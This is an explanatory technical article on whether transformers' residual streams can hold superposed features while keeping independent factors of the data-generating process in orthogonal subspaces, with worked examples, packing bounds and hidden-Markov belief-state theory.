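# Superposition and Factored Codes in the Residual Stream: Can Independent Parts of the World Have Orthogonal Subspaces?

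## What superposition and factored codes claim

Superposition and factored codes are two accounts of how a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, arranges information in its internal vectors. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more properties of its input than its vectors have dimensions, so the directions representing those properties overlap. According to the factored account, a transformer represents each independent part of the process behind its training data in its own set of dimensions, at right angles to the others. Whether both accounts can hold in one network depends partly on how strictly one interprets "at right angles".

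### The residual stream and its directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token from the ones before it. At every token position it holds a vector, a list of D numbers, which starts out as a representation of the token. Each layer reads this vector, computes an update and adds it to the vector. The vector after any layer therefore equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the attention modules (which carry information between positions) and all the multi-layer perceptrons (which transform it within a position) up to that point (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*). This running sum is called the residual stream, and D is its width. Anything one layer computes for a later layer to use has to fit into vectors of this size.

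A feature is a property of the input whose value the network represents, such as "this text is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the simplest picture of how a vector can hold many features. Each feature i has a direction wᵢ, and the vector is the sum f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where fᵢ is the current value of feature i. In the classic example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

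One can read a feature by taking the dot product of the whole vector with that feature's direction. If the direction is orthogonal to all the others, meaning their dot products are zero, the result depends on that feature alone. Otherwise, the result also includes a contribution from every active feature whose direction is not orthogonal to it, an error called interference. A space of D dimensions can have at most D mutually orthogonal directions.

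The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. If we rotated the whole stream and undid the rotation in the weights that read from it, the model would behave identically. Elhage and colleagues call this a non-privileged basis. Rotation preserves the angles between directions, so any claim about the stream's geometry has to be about angles.

### Superposition

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of features as being in superposition if it meets two conditions. Every feature in the set must have a nonzero dot product with at least one other, and a single decoder must be able to recover all of their values to within a chosen tolerance. The paper measures recovery by R², the share of a feature's variance that the decoder reproduces. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.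 Without the second condition, any set of overlapping directions would qualify, including one from which nothing can be recovered. The definition does not require more features than dimensions. Some features must overlap when there are more than D of them, but a network with D or fewer could overlap its features too.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest worked case, two features in one dimension. The features are independent, and each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The encoder points them in opposite directions along a line, so the stored number is h = f₁ − f₂. The decoder reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

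Three of the four possible inputs come back exactly right. The fourth, in which both features equal 1, gives h = 0, and the decoder reports that neither is present. This happens with probability p² and costs each feature a squared error of 1. A feature's variance is p(1 − p), so

R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

R² is about 0.89 when p is 0.1 and about 0.99 when p is 0.01. A linear decoder, which can only rescale and shift h, does much worse on such rare features. Each feature contributes half the variance of h, and rescaling cannot separate the two contributions, so the best linear R² is 1/2 at every p. The linear decoder scores better only when features are active more than a third of the time. Storing the first feature exactly and always reporting the second as absent would give a total error of p, compared with 2p² for the shared code, so sharing has the lower error whenever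 p is below one half.

Shi and colleagues warn that, because of this, a low score on a linear probe does not necessarily mean that a property is absent from a trained network. A linear probe is a linear map fitted to predict a known property from the network's activations. In the example, all of the ReLU decoder's error comes from inputs where both features are active. If the two features never occurred together, the decoder would make no errors, however common each feature was.

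Prieto and colleagues call superposition non-linear when only a non-linear decoder reaches the tolerance, as in this case. Superposition can also be linear if the features vary together. For example, "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear in the same texts. When their directions point partly the same way, the presence of one word raises the reading for the other. This interference helps because the higher reading is usually correct.

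Superposition is easy to confuse with polysemanticity, the earlier finding that many single neurons respond to several unrelated things. Superposition would explain polysemanticity, since a network with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons and the code is rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, yet the two directions are still orthogonal and no information is lost. Chan (2024), in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, adds a case in which mixed neurons are the natural way to perform a computation. A small network can multiply x by y by computing (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. Its neurons respond to both inputs, although the problem has only two dimensions and the network has enough room for both. Barez and colleagues accordingly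 still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis that polysemantic neurons do not establish.

### Factors and the two ways to track them

The factored account starts from the process that produces the data. Suppose a listener lives between two neighbours who never meet. On any day each neighbour is well, coming down with a cold, or ill, but the listener hears only coughs through the walls. Each neighbour's health is a factor, meaning a part of the process with its own hidden state. A cough through the left wall is evidence only about the left neighbour, so the listener can keep a separate running estimate for each neighbour. The factors are conditionally independent because, given everything the listener has heard, learning the state of one gives no further information about the other.

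Now suppose the coughs come up a shared stairwell and the listener cannot tell whose they are. The neighbours' colds are still independent, but hearing a night of coughing makes the listener's estimates of them dependent. If the listener then learns that the left neighbour is well, they should think it more likely that the right one is ill.

Factors can have some real influence on each other and still be conditionally independent. Suppose the right neighbour shuts her window whenever she hears coughing next door, which changes her own chances of a cold. Separate estimates still suffice, because the listener heard the same cough. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) imposes conditional independence on its data. The observations there are tokens, and nothing about a token reveals that it combines the outputs of several factors.

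To track one neighbour, a predictor needs the probabilities of its three states. These sum to one, so storing two numbers is enough. For two neighbours, a joint code holds a probability for each of the nine combinations of states, which takes eight numbers, while a factored code holds two numbers for each neighbour, or four in all. Five three-state factors have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so the joint code needs 242 dimensions and the factored code needs 10. With ten factors, the joint code needs 59,048 dimensions and the factored code needs 20.

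The joint code's extra dimensions let it represent dependencies between factors, such as "one of them is ill, but I can't tell which", which the factored code cannot represent. When the factors are conditionally independent, no such dependencies arise, and Shai and colleagues prove that the factored code then loses no information.

They also propose that transformers tend to use the factored code even where the joint code would predict better, and that each factor's subspace (the dimensions carrying its estimate) is orthogonal to the others. Orthogonality doesn't follow from the dimension count. Ten dimensions could also hold five two-dimensional subspaces that aren't orthogonal, and a suitable linear decoder could still separate them perfectly. A low dimension count in a trained network is therefore evidence for factoring, but not for orthogonality.

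### The apparent conflict

Superposition seems to describe a model with too many features for its dimensions, so the features overlap, while the factored account seems to describe a model with dimensions to spare. Shai and colleagues also see a disagreement. They attribute to Elhage and colleagues the assumption that all concepts would be orthogonal if there were enough dimensions. They reject this assumption because, within a factor's subspace, contexts that lead to similar predictions get similar vectors, and this overlap serves a purpose.

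Part of the conflict comes from counting different things. Chan's example is a library in which each book has a genre (fantasy, science fiction or historical fiction) and a language (English, Hindi, French or Chinese). The library has seven sparse features, such as "is in Hindi" and "is fantasy", each inactive on most inputs. It has only two factors, genre and language, which are variables that take a value for every book.

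A single code can fit both descriptions. The three genre directions can lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and the four language directions can point at the corners of a regular tetrahedron in a three-dimensional space orthogonal to that plane. This gives seven feature directions in five dimensions, each overlapping with the others of its own kind. A linear decoder can still read every value because a book has exactly one genre and one language. The features meet both of Prieto and colleagues' conditions for superposition, and the two factors are exactly orthogonal.

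So superposition and factored codes are compatible in principle. The difficulty begins when there are more factors than the residual stream can hold in orthogonal subspaces. A three-state factor takes two dimensions, so a residual stream of width 120, the size in Shai and colleagues' main experiments, can hold at most 60 such factors orthogonally. Their data had five factors. The number of factors behind ordinary text is unknown, but it could easily exceed 60.

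### Three meanings of "coexist"

**Exact orthogonality of all factors** means that every factor's subspace is orthogonal to every other, and superposition happens only inside subspaces. The claim is false for any network that represents factors whose dimensions add up to more than the network's width. Confirming the claim by measurement is harder than refuting it, because training leaves small overlaps. Shai and colleagues describe the orthogonality in their own networks as approximate. Experiments on small networks trained on known factors can at best show the overlaps shrinking towards zero.

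**Approximate orthogonality** allows the subspaces to be slightly off perpendicular. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) defines two subspaces as δ-orthogonal if the dot product of any unit vector in one with any unit vector in the other is at most δ in absolute value. It then restates the superposition hypothesis with subspaces in place of single directions. In this version, the activation vector is a sum of far more features than it has dimensions, and these features are sparse, low-dimensional and pairwise δ-orthogonal. One of the paper's examples is a circle on which a language model places the days of the week.

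This meaning allows some interference so that more factors fit in the space, and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces determines how many fit for a given amount of interference. It is also the easiest of the three to confirm by accident, because random subspaces of a wide space are nearly orthogonal. A small measured overlap is therefore weak evidence until it is compared with the overlap expected by chance. A successful probe shows only that the information can be read from the vector. Interventions are a more direct test. If a researcher changes the part of the vector that lies in one factor's subspace, the model's behaviour should change with respect to that factor and barely at all with respect to others.

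**Orthogonality only among factors in use at the same time.** The closest published statement of this idea is in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025), which argues that superposition causes little interference more because features are mutually exclusive than because they are sparse. If at most one feature in a group is active at a time, the group can share a subspace with little interference, but groups that are active together need orthogonal subspaces. The two-features-in-one-dimension example supports this, since its only errors came when both features were active.

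Huang and Hahn apply the argument to features within a group. The same argument applied to whole factors would allow the state of a chess game and the stage of a recipe to share dimensions, because few texts contain both. Total capacity could then far exceed the width of the residual stream, although the factors active in any one context would still have to fit within it. Later layers would also need some signal of which factor is present. Without one, they would process a chess position as a cooking step.

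Under this meaning, independent factors that are often active together are predicted to be orthogonal, while factors that are never active together may overlap freely. Testing this requires data on which factors occur together, as well as measurements of overlap. The prediction applies only to independent factors. Prieto and colleagues found the opposite pattern for correlated features, whose directions align because they occur together. A survey of a language model that mixed independent and correlated features could therefore find almost any relation between overlap and co-occurrence.

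## How many subspaces fit in a given width, and at what cost

N factors in exactly orthogonal subspaces of k dimensions each need Nk mutually orthogonal directions, so they fit in a residual stream of width D only if Nk is at most D. The smallest GPT-2 model has a width of 768, which is enough for 384 three-state factors (k = 2). With a 385th factor, at least one pair of subspaces can't be orthogonal.

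A short calculation gives the minimum overlap. How much harm the overlap does also depends on how many factors are active at once and on how later layers read them.

### The least possible overlap

Two k-dimensional subspaces have k principal angles between them, just as two lines through the origin have one angle. The first is the smallest angle between any line in one subspace and any line in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between lines perpendicular to those already used in the same subspace. The subspace overlap is the average of the squared cosines of these angles, which is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 for identical ones. If Pᵢ is the matrix that projects orthogonally onto subspace i, the overlap of i and j equals tr(PᵢPⱼ)/k, where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

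The Welch bound of 1974 limits how close to orthogonal a set of single directions can be. Among N unit vectors in D dimensions, with N at least D, some pair has a squared dot product of at least (N − D)/(D(N − 1)). For three vectors in a plane, the bound is 1/4, and vectors 120 degrees apart meet it exactly, since the cosine of 120 degrees is −1/2.

Fickus, Jasper and colleagues (2017), in *A brief introduction to equi-chordal and equi-isoclinic tight fusion frames*, give a proof that works for subspaces as well. Add up all the projections to get S = P₁ + … + P_N. Each projection has trace k, so S has trace Nk, and its D eigenvalues add up to Nk. For a fixed total, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, so

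‖S‖² ≥ (Nk)²/D,

where ‖S‖² is the sum of the squared entries of S, which equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues. Multiplying out the left-hand side gives Nk from the terms that pair each projection with itself, plus tr(PᵢPⱼ) for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of different factors. In terms of the average overlap, that is

‖S‖² = Nk + N(N − 1)k × (average overlap).

Putting the two lines together,

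average overlap ≥ (Nk − D)/(D(N − 1)).

With k = 1, the right-hand side is again the Welch bound. The average reaches its minimum exactly when S is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that the subspaces together cover every direction equally. The largest overlap between any pair is at least the average, so the same bound applies to it, and it meets the bound only if all pairs also overlap equally. *Robust Dimension Reduction, Fusion Frames, and Grassmannian Packings* (2007) proves that arrangements that meet the bound are optimal packings, in which the closest pair of subspaces is as far apart as possible.

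Fickus and colleagues derive a matching limit for the largest single cosine between vectors from two different subspaces. For some pair of subspaces, the square of this cosine must also be at least (Nk − D)/(D(N − 1)). This limit is too low when the subspaces are large compared with the space. Two three-dimensional subspaces of a five-dimensional space always share a line, so their largest cosine is 1, but the formula gives only 0.45. Iverson and O (2025), in *Dimension-counting bounds for equi-isoclinic subspaces*, prove a second limit that covers such cases. If Nk > D > k, some pair has a cosine of at least 1/⌊D/k⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For three four-dimensional subspaces in ten dimensions, this gives 0.5, while the Welch-type formula gives 0.32. The second limit doesn't improve on the first when many small factors share a wide stream.

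### A thousand factors in 768 dimensions

For 1,000 three-state factors and a width of 768, the smallest possible average overlap is (2,000 − 768)/(768 × 999), or about 0.0016. A set of planes that reaches this minimum can be built from 1,000 unit vectors that cover a 384-dimensional space evenly, which exist whenever there are at least as many vectors as dimensions. Replacing every coordinate with a pair of coordinates turns each vector into a plane, and the planes cover 768 dimensions evenly. The largest cosine between vectors in different planes is at least √0.0016 = 0.04, so no arrangement of these factors is δ-orthogonal, as Engels and colleagues define it, for a δ below 0.04.

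An overlap of 0.0016 can produce more interference than signal when all 1,000 factors are active. Suppose each factor adds an independent random vector with the same variance in every direction of its plane. Projecting the sum onto one factor's plane returns that factor's own vector plus a small component from each of the other 999. Each of these components has on average 0.0016 times the variance of the factor's own vector, so together their variance is about 1.6 times the signal's.

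The 1,000 factors have 2,000 independent values of equal variance, which a linear decoder has to rebuild from 768 numbers. Shi and colleagues show that any such decoder must lose at least (2,000 − 768)/2,000 of the total variance, so a better linear readout can recover at most 768/2,000, or 38%, on average. For evenly spread planes, dividing the projected reading by 2.6 is enough to reach this limit.

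If only 20 of the factors are active, the interference in an active factor's reading falls to 19 × 0.0016, about 3% of the signal, even though the planes and their pairwise overlaps are unchanged. The same geometry can therefore fail or work well depending on how many factors are active at once, so low pairwise overlap alone is weak evidence that sharing works.

Inactive factors complicate this. Projecting onto an inactive factor's plane should return zero, but it picks up the projections of the 20 active factors, with about 3.2% of the variance of a real signal. Across the 980 inactive factors, these false readings add up to about 31 times the variance of one signal, compared with 20 times for the real signals. The total error is still 1.6 times the total signal variance, and the 38% ceiling still holds for every linear decoder when averaged over all inputs. Sparse use spreads the error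 thinly over many inactive factors, where a non-linear step can remove most of it.

A threshold is one such step. Suppose active factors contribute vectors of a fixed length. The interference at an inactive factor is then typically 18% as long (the square root of 3.2%). If the interference is roughly Gaussian, a threshold at half the fixed length lets through about one inactive factor in 2,400, or one false alarm every two or three inputs. The ReLU in the example of two features sharing one dimension also filters out interference.

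The average overlap also doesn't show which pairs overlap. A network could tilt all 1,000 planes slightly towards one another, or it could use 384 exactly orthogonal planes and assign two or three factors to each. In the second arrangement, almost all pairs have an overlap of 0 and a few have an overlap of 1, so the average is 0.0017, barely above the minimum. With 20 factors active at random, the average interference is again about 3%, but now about 3% of readings are completely confused and the rest have no interference. If factors that share a plane are never active together, there is no interference. The factors in use at any one time are then orthogonal, even though the average overlap is almost the same as that of 1,000 evenly spread planes. Distinguishing the two arrangements requires looking at individual pairs and at which factors occur together.

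### Overlap by chance

The overlap between random subspaces is a natural baseline for any measured overlap. In D dimensions, a random k-dimensional subspace captures on average k/D of any fixed vector's squared length, so two such subspaces overlap by k/D on average. For planes in 120 dimensions, this average is 0.017, with a standard deviation of about 0.012, and fewer than one random pair in a hundred overlaps by less than 0.001.

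The relevant D may be much smaller than the width of the network. In Shai and colleagues' main experiments, the activations of networks of width 120 concentrate in about ten dimensions, and any subspaces found in those activations must share them. Two random planes within 12 dimensions overlap by 0.17 on average. A measured overlap of 0.05 would be three times the chance level for the full width but less than a third of the chance level for the space the network uses. The second comparison is fairer for judging whether training has pushed the factors apart.

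A network with far more factors than fit orthogonally can't keep their average overlap much below the random baseline, however well it arranges them. At a width of 768, random planes overlap by 0.0026 on average, while the best arrangement of 1,000 planes achieves 0.0016. As N grows, the minimum average, (Nk − D)/(D(N − 1)), rises towards the baseline of k/D. Fickus and colleagues also report a bound on the worst pair, due to Conway, Hardin and Sloane. It implies that with more than D(D + 1)/2 subspaces, or 295,296 at a width of 768, some pair has to overlap by at least k/D. A network could still keep a chosen subset of factors well separated.

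If directions can overlap by a fixed amount, the number that fit grows exponentially with the width, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out when they proposed superposition. In 768 dimensions, a random construction in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) guarantees about 2,000 directions whose dot products all stay below 0.2, and about 30 million if the limit is 0.3.

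The guarantee is weaker for subspaces. Engels and colleagues prove that at least (1/k) × exp(C × Dδ²/k²) subspaces of dimension k can be pairwise δ-orthogonal, where C is a constant. Their proof starts from a large set of nearly orthogonal directions and divides them into groups of k. The small dot products between directions in different groups can add up, so the individual directions have to be about k times closer to orthogonal than the subspaces do, which is why k² appears in the exponent. Their upper bound hardly depends on k, so the gap between the two bounds is very wide. They note that if the true maximum is near the lower bound, there would be strong pressure on a network to fit every feature into as few dimensions as possible.

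These counts concern pairs only. With dot products of up to 0.3, four other active features can add up to 1.2 times the signal.

### Overlap inside one factor

Overlap between directions doesn't always cause errors. Consider a single three-state factor, for which the network has to represent a belief: three probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ that add up to one. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane, and store the belief as

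h = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + p₃w₃.

The dot product of any two of the vectors is −1/2, so the directions overlap heavily. Reading the first state along its own direction gives

w₁·h = p₁ − (p₂ + p₃)/2.

Because the probabilities add up to one, p₂ + p₃ is 1 − p₁, and the right-hand side becomes (3p₁ − 1)/2. Solving for p₁, and doing the same for the other states, gives

pᵢ = (1 + 2wᵢ·h)/3.

This is exact for every belief. If the first state is certain, h equals w₁ and the formula returns 1, 0 and 0. If all three states are equally likely, h is the zero vector and the formula returns 1/3 for each.

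The overlap even contributes to the reading. When p₁ rises, the sum of the other two probabilities falls by the same amount. Their directions point partly away from w₁, so this fall also raises the reading along w₁. For each unit of change in p₁, the reading changes by 1.5 units, one from p₁ itself and half from the other two states. This ratio is constant, so a linear decoder corrects for it with a constant factor.

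Prieto and colleagues give the general condition. The rank of the features' covariance matrix is the number of dimensions in which the features vary, and a linear decoder can recover them exactly when this rank is no larger than the number of dimensions that store them. Three probabilities that add up to one vary in only two dimensions, so a linear decoder can recover them from the plane. The three state features are therefore in linear superposition under the formal definition, like the genres in the library example. The same holds for k + 1 states at the corners of a regular simplex in k dimensions, where pᵢ = (1 + k wᵢ·h)/(k + 1). The four languages of the library are the case k = 3.

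The code would break if the three features could vary freely. Shi and colleagues point out that three equally active features at 120 degrees sum to zero, so an input with all three active produces the same vector as an input with none, and no decoder can tell the two apart. Beliefs avoid this collision because the probabilities of a factor add up to one on every input, so they cannot all be zero. This makes beliefs a safer case than correlated words such as "December" and "Christmas", which only usually occur together.

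The formula for pᵢ stays exact if another factor adds a vector to the stream that is orthogonal to the plane, so vectors within a factor can overlap while different factors stay orthogonal. If the added vector v has a component in the plane, the reading is off by 2wᵢ·v/3, and no sum rule relates v to the belief being read.

### How much width a decoder needs

After a normalisation step, each layer of a transformer starts by applying linear maps to the residual stream, so it matters whether a linear map can pick out one factor from a sum of several.

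Garg and colleagues distinguish two vectors for each feature: the representation vector, which the network adds to the stream when the feature is present, and the probe vector, which a decoder uses to read the feature. For the reading to be accurate, each feature's probe has to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' representation vectors, but the representation vectors needn't be orthogonal to each other. For example, two features whose representation vectors are 60 degrees apart can both be read perfectly if each one's probe is orthogonal to the other's representation vector.

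When two features are not orthogonal, a probe that reads one and ignores the other has to be longer, which amplifies noise. If the angle between the features is 60 degrees, the probe has to be 1.15 times as long as it would be for orthogonal features, and at 10 degrees almost six times as long. A linear decoder can likewise separate factors at any angle if their subspaces are linearly independent, but noise is lowest when the subspaces are orthogonal.

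Garg and colleagues give an extreme example, in which they add one long common vector to every representation vector and another, nearly orthogonal to the first, to every probe. All the representation vectors then point in almost the same direction, and linear reading still works. This requires long vectors. If all vectors have a length close to one, the representation vectors must be nearly orthogonal. In a trained network, however, a high measured overlap could come from a shared component that later layers do not respond to.

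When there are more features than dimensions, the required width depends on the decoder. Suppose there are m features with values between −1 and 1, at most s of them are active on any input, and the decoder must recover every value to within a fixed tolerance ε. Garg and colleagues prove that for a single linear decoder that works on every such input, a width of order s² log m is enough and a width of order (s²/log s) × log(m/s) is necessary. Older results from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, show that a non-linear decoder needs only a width of order s log(m/s). This decoder picks the feature vector with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed activation. It must be given the feature directions in advance.

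The square in the linear result comes from the worst case, where s features are active and a reading collects up to s errors, all with the same sign. Each dot product must therefore stay below ε/s, and nearly orthogonal directions with dot products that small need a width proportional to s²/ε². For the lower bound, Garg and colleagues show that if the space is too narrow, every large enough group of features contains an interfering pair. By a counting argument, some feature then has at least 2s interfering partners, and at least s of them shift its reading in the same direction. Activating those s together makes the decoder fail. They also show that the lower bound carries over to deciding whether each feature is present, so adding a bias and an activation function such as ReLU to a linear probe does not significantly raise the number of features that fit.

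This is compatible with thresholds being useful, because the two results use different standards. If a guarantee must hold for every input, the code that stores two features in one dimension fails, however rare its errors are.

Most inputs do not combine the s worst features. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) studies the typical case, in which the directions are random and the set of active features is fixed beforehand. Errors of random sign partly cancel, so the total of s errors is roughly √s times a single error, rather than s times. Without noise, a width of (2s/ε²) × ln(2m/q) is enough to keep the errors in all m readings within ε, except with probability q. In simulations with 2 to 24 active features in 64 to 512 dimensions, a sharper Gaussian version of the formula closely matched the observed failure rates where failures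 were rare.

The difference is large in practice. For a million features with 20 active, a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, Vompa's formula gives a width of about 3,100. The construction that Garg and colleagues use for the guarantee on every input requires about 88,000. The sparse decoder requires s log(m/s), which is about 216, times a moderate constant. Under Vompa's guarantee, however, a trained network will still misread some rare combinations of features, because it has one fixed set of directions and meets a great many inputs.

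It is less clear whether trained transformers ever use anything like the sparse decoder. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative decoders of this type, so they could in principle pack features more densely than a linear probe can read.

All of these widths treat features as single directions. The corresponding theory for factors concerns block-sparse vectors, whose nonzero entries come in groups. *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces* (2008) shows that a sum of vectors from a few of many subspaces is equivalent to a block-sparse vector with one block per subspace. According to *Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (2008), a decoder that uses the block structure can recover s active blocks of size k out of N from a width of order sk + s log(N/s), while one that ignores it needs sk log(N/s). The sk term is the width needed for the values in the active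 blocks, and s log(N/s) is the width needed to identify those blocks. With 20 active factors out of 1,000 and ten dimensions per factor, the two widths are about 280 and 780, again up to constants. For three-state factors, which take two dimensions each, they are about 120 and 160, so using the block structure saves little.

Guarantees based on the angles between subspaces are much more conservative. Iverson and O show that if the largest cosine between any two subspaces is μ, then any set of up to 1/μ of them is linearly independent. For 1,000 planes in 768 dimensions, μ is at least 0.04, so this argument covers at most 25 planes, which a decoder could separate exactly if given the list of active factors. Without the list, two different sets of active factors must never produce the same vector, which halves the number to 12. Counting dimensions alone would allow up to 384 active factors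 for a decoder given the list.

Much of this caution comes from assuming that every pair of subspaces overlaps as much as the worst pair. *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals* (2009) improves on treating all directions separately by measuring the overlap between whole blocks, which is never larger than the worst overlap between single directions. *Block-Sparse Recovery via Convex Optimization* (2011) instead adds up the overlaps between one subspace and the s others that overlap with it most. If each factor has one close neighbour and is nearly orthogonal to the rest, that total is hardly larger for 20 active factors than for two, so the conditions for recovery are weaker.

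## When a predictor can track each factor separately without loss

A network can use the factored code without losing accuracy only if the process that generates its data allows it, which depends on what each token reveals about the factors. The theory behind this condition describes the data with hidden Markov models.

### The predictive vector

A hidden Markov model is always in one of a fixed set of hidden states. At each step it emits a token and moves to its next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each token x has a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the model, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j.

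The smallest example in Shai and colleagues uses a two-state process with two adjustable probabilities, both set to 1/2 here. In state 1, the process always emits a 1 and then stays or moves to state 2 with equal probability. In state 2, it is equally likely to emit a 0 and return to state 1 or to emit a 1 and stay. With a semicolon between rows, its matrices are

T⁽⁰⁾ = [0, 0; 1/2, 0] and T⁽¹⁾ = [1/2, 1/2; 0, 1/2].

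An observer who sees the tokens but not the states can hold a belief η, a row of probabilities for the states. When token x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability the observer gave to x, and dividing by it makes the new belief sum to one. Starting from [1/2, 1/2], a 1 gives ηT⁽¹⁾ = [1/4, 1/2], which sums to 3/4, so the new belief is [1/3, 2/3]. A 0 gives [1, 0], because the process is always in state 1 after emitting a 0.

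This belief is the predictive vector of the process. Two histories that lead to the same belief give the same probabilities for every possible future, so an observer needs to remember only the belief. If the entries of the vector don't have to be probabilities, the same update also works for some processes that no finite hidden Markov model can generate. Two of the five factors in Shai and colleagues' experiments are of this kind, and each has a predictive vector of three numbers.

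### Predictive vectors in transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, found that small transformers represent beliefs about the hidden state of the process generating their data, even though they are trained only to predict the next token. Their first process had three hidden states, and the possible beliefs about which state it is in form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. A linear map from the trained network's 64-dimensional residual stream reproduced this pattern. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the fitted map sent every input to the middle of the triangle.

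Their second process emits two random bits followed by a bit that is 1 only if the first two differ. A predictor can hold 36 beliefs about the process's state, many of which give the same next-token prediction and differ only about later tokens. The network preserved these distinctions, since distances between the true beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between its representations, compared with 31% for distances between next-token predictions. However, no single layer held all of this information, and the linear map worked only on the activations of all layers together.

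Experiments found that beliefs were represented linearly, but the theory does not require this. The 2024 paper cites a hand-built transformer that predicts the second process perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly.

Later work found similar representations in large models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. The result is weaker for data closer to ordinary text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), the text carried a hidden variable with eight states, and the best layer gave an R² of 0.49.

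In 2024, Shai and colleagues inferred that a model with the lowest possible loss needs about as many residual-stream dimensions as the smallest generator of its data has states. They noted that board games or natural language would require more dimensions than the residual stream has. The 2026 theory identifies processes for which far fewer dimensions are enough.

### From a tensor product to a direct sum

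Now suppose two independent copies of the two-state process run side by side. The observer sees one token for each pair of outputs: A for 00, B for 01, C for 10 and D for 11. The four joint states are (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2).

If the observer's beliefs about the two factors are independent, the probability of each joint state is the product of two separate probabilities. The resulting list is the tensor product of the two beliefs, written ⊗:

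[a, b] ⊗ [c, d] = [ac, ad, bc, bd].

A joint belief of this form is called a product state. The tensor product of two matrices likewise contains every product of an entry of one with an entry of the other. Token D means that both copies emitted a 1, so its matrix is T⁽¹⁾ ⊗ T⁽¹⁾, which has the rows

- (1,1): 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4
- (1,2): 0, 1/4, 0, 1/4
- (2,1): 0, 0, 1/4, 1/4
- (2,2): 0, 0, 0, 1/4.

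Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 1/4 for each joint state and sees a D. Multiplying by the matrix gives [1/16, 2/16, 2/16, 4/16], which sums to 9/16, so the new joint belief is [1/9, 2/9, 2/9, 4/9].

Updating each factor separately is less work. Each copy emitted a 1, so each belief moves from [1/2, 1/2] to [1/3, 2/3], as before. The tensor product of these two beliefs is again [1/9, 2/9, 2/9, 4/9].

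The two methods agree because of a general rule of tensor products:

(η₁ ⊗ η₂)(T₁ ⊗ T₂) = η₁T₁ ⊗ η₂T₂.

Shai and colleagues call a process conditionally independent if every token's matrix is a tensor product with one piece per factor. In such a process, a belief that starts as a product state remains one after every token, for any number of factors. If the factors are slightly correlated in the starting belief, the correlation generally fades as tokens arrive.

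A linear map then produces the factored code. Summing the joint probabilities over the states of the second factor gives the belief about the first. In the example, the first factor has probability 1/9 + 2/9 = 1/3 of being in state 1 and 2/9 + 4/9 = 2/3 of being in state 2. The map can place each factor's belief in its own orthogonal subspace, an arrangement called a direct sum. The total dimension is Σ(dₙ − 1), where dₙ is the number of states of factor n.

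When each factor has two states, half the difference between their probabilities is enough to specify the belief about that factor. The belief after D becomes the point (−1/6, −1/6) in a square whose sides run from −1/2 to 1/2. This point determines both factor beliefs, and multiplying them gives all four joint probabilities. The map is therefore lossless on product states, but its inverse isn't linear because it requires multiplication.

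Both codes carry the same information, but they look different in a network's activations. Two-factor product states satisfy the equation

P(1,1) × P(2,2) = P(1,2) × P(2,1),

which defines a curved surface inside the three-dimensional space of joint beliefs. The surface has only two dimensions, but it bends through all three, so a principal component analysis of the joint code would generally find three dimensions. It would find two for the factored code. With five three-state factors, the gap is wide enough to make the codes easy to tell apart.

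### Factors that influence each other

One factor can respond to another's output without breaking the condition. Suppose the second copy changes its behaviour whenever the first emits a 1. It then leaves state 1 with probability 1/4 instead of 1/2, and in state 2 it emits a 0 and returns to state 1 with probability 3/4. An observer who sees a D knows that the first copy emitted a 1, and so knows which matrix applies to the second. If both beliefs start again at [1/2, 1/2], the belief about the first copy becomes [1/3, 2/3] and the belief about the second becomes [3/5, 2/5]. The joint belief is still their tensor product.

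An observer who missed the token would have to average over everything the first copy might have emitted. This would introduce a correlation between their beliefs about the two copies, which seeing the token removes. In this example, they would give the second copy a 5/8 chance of being in state 1 if the first is in state 1, and 3/4 if the first is in state 2.

The same reasoning applies at the start of a sequence. The long-run average distribution over hidden states describes an observer who has seen no tokens, so it is generally not a product state when the factors influence each other. The exact theorem therefore needs a process that starts from a different distribution, such as one where all joint states are equally likely.

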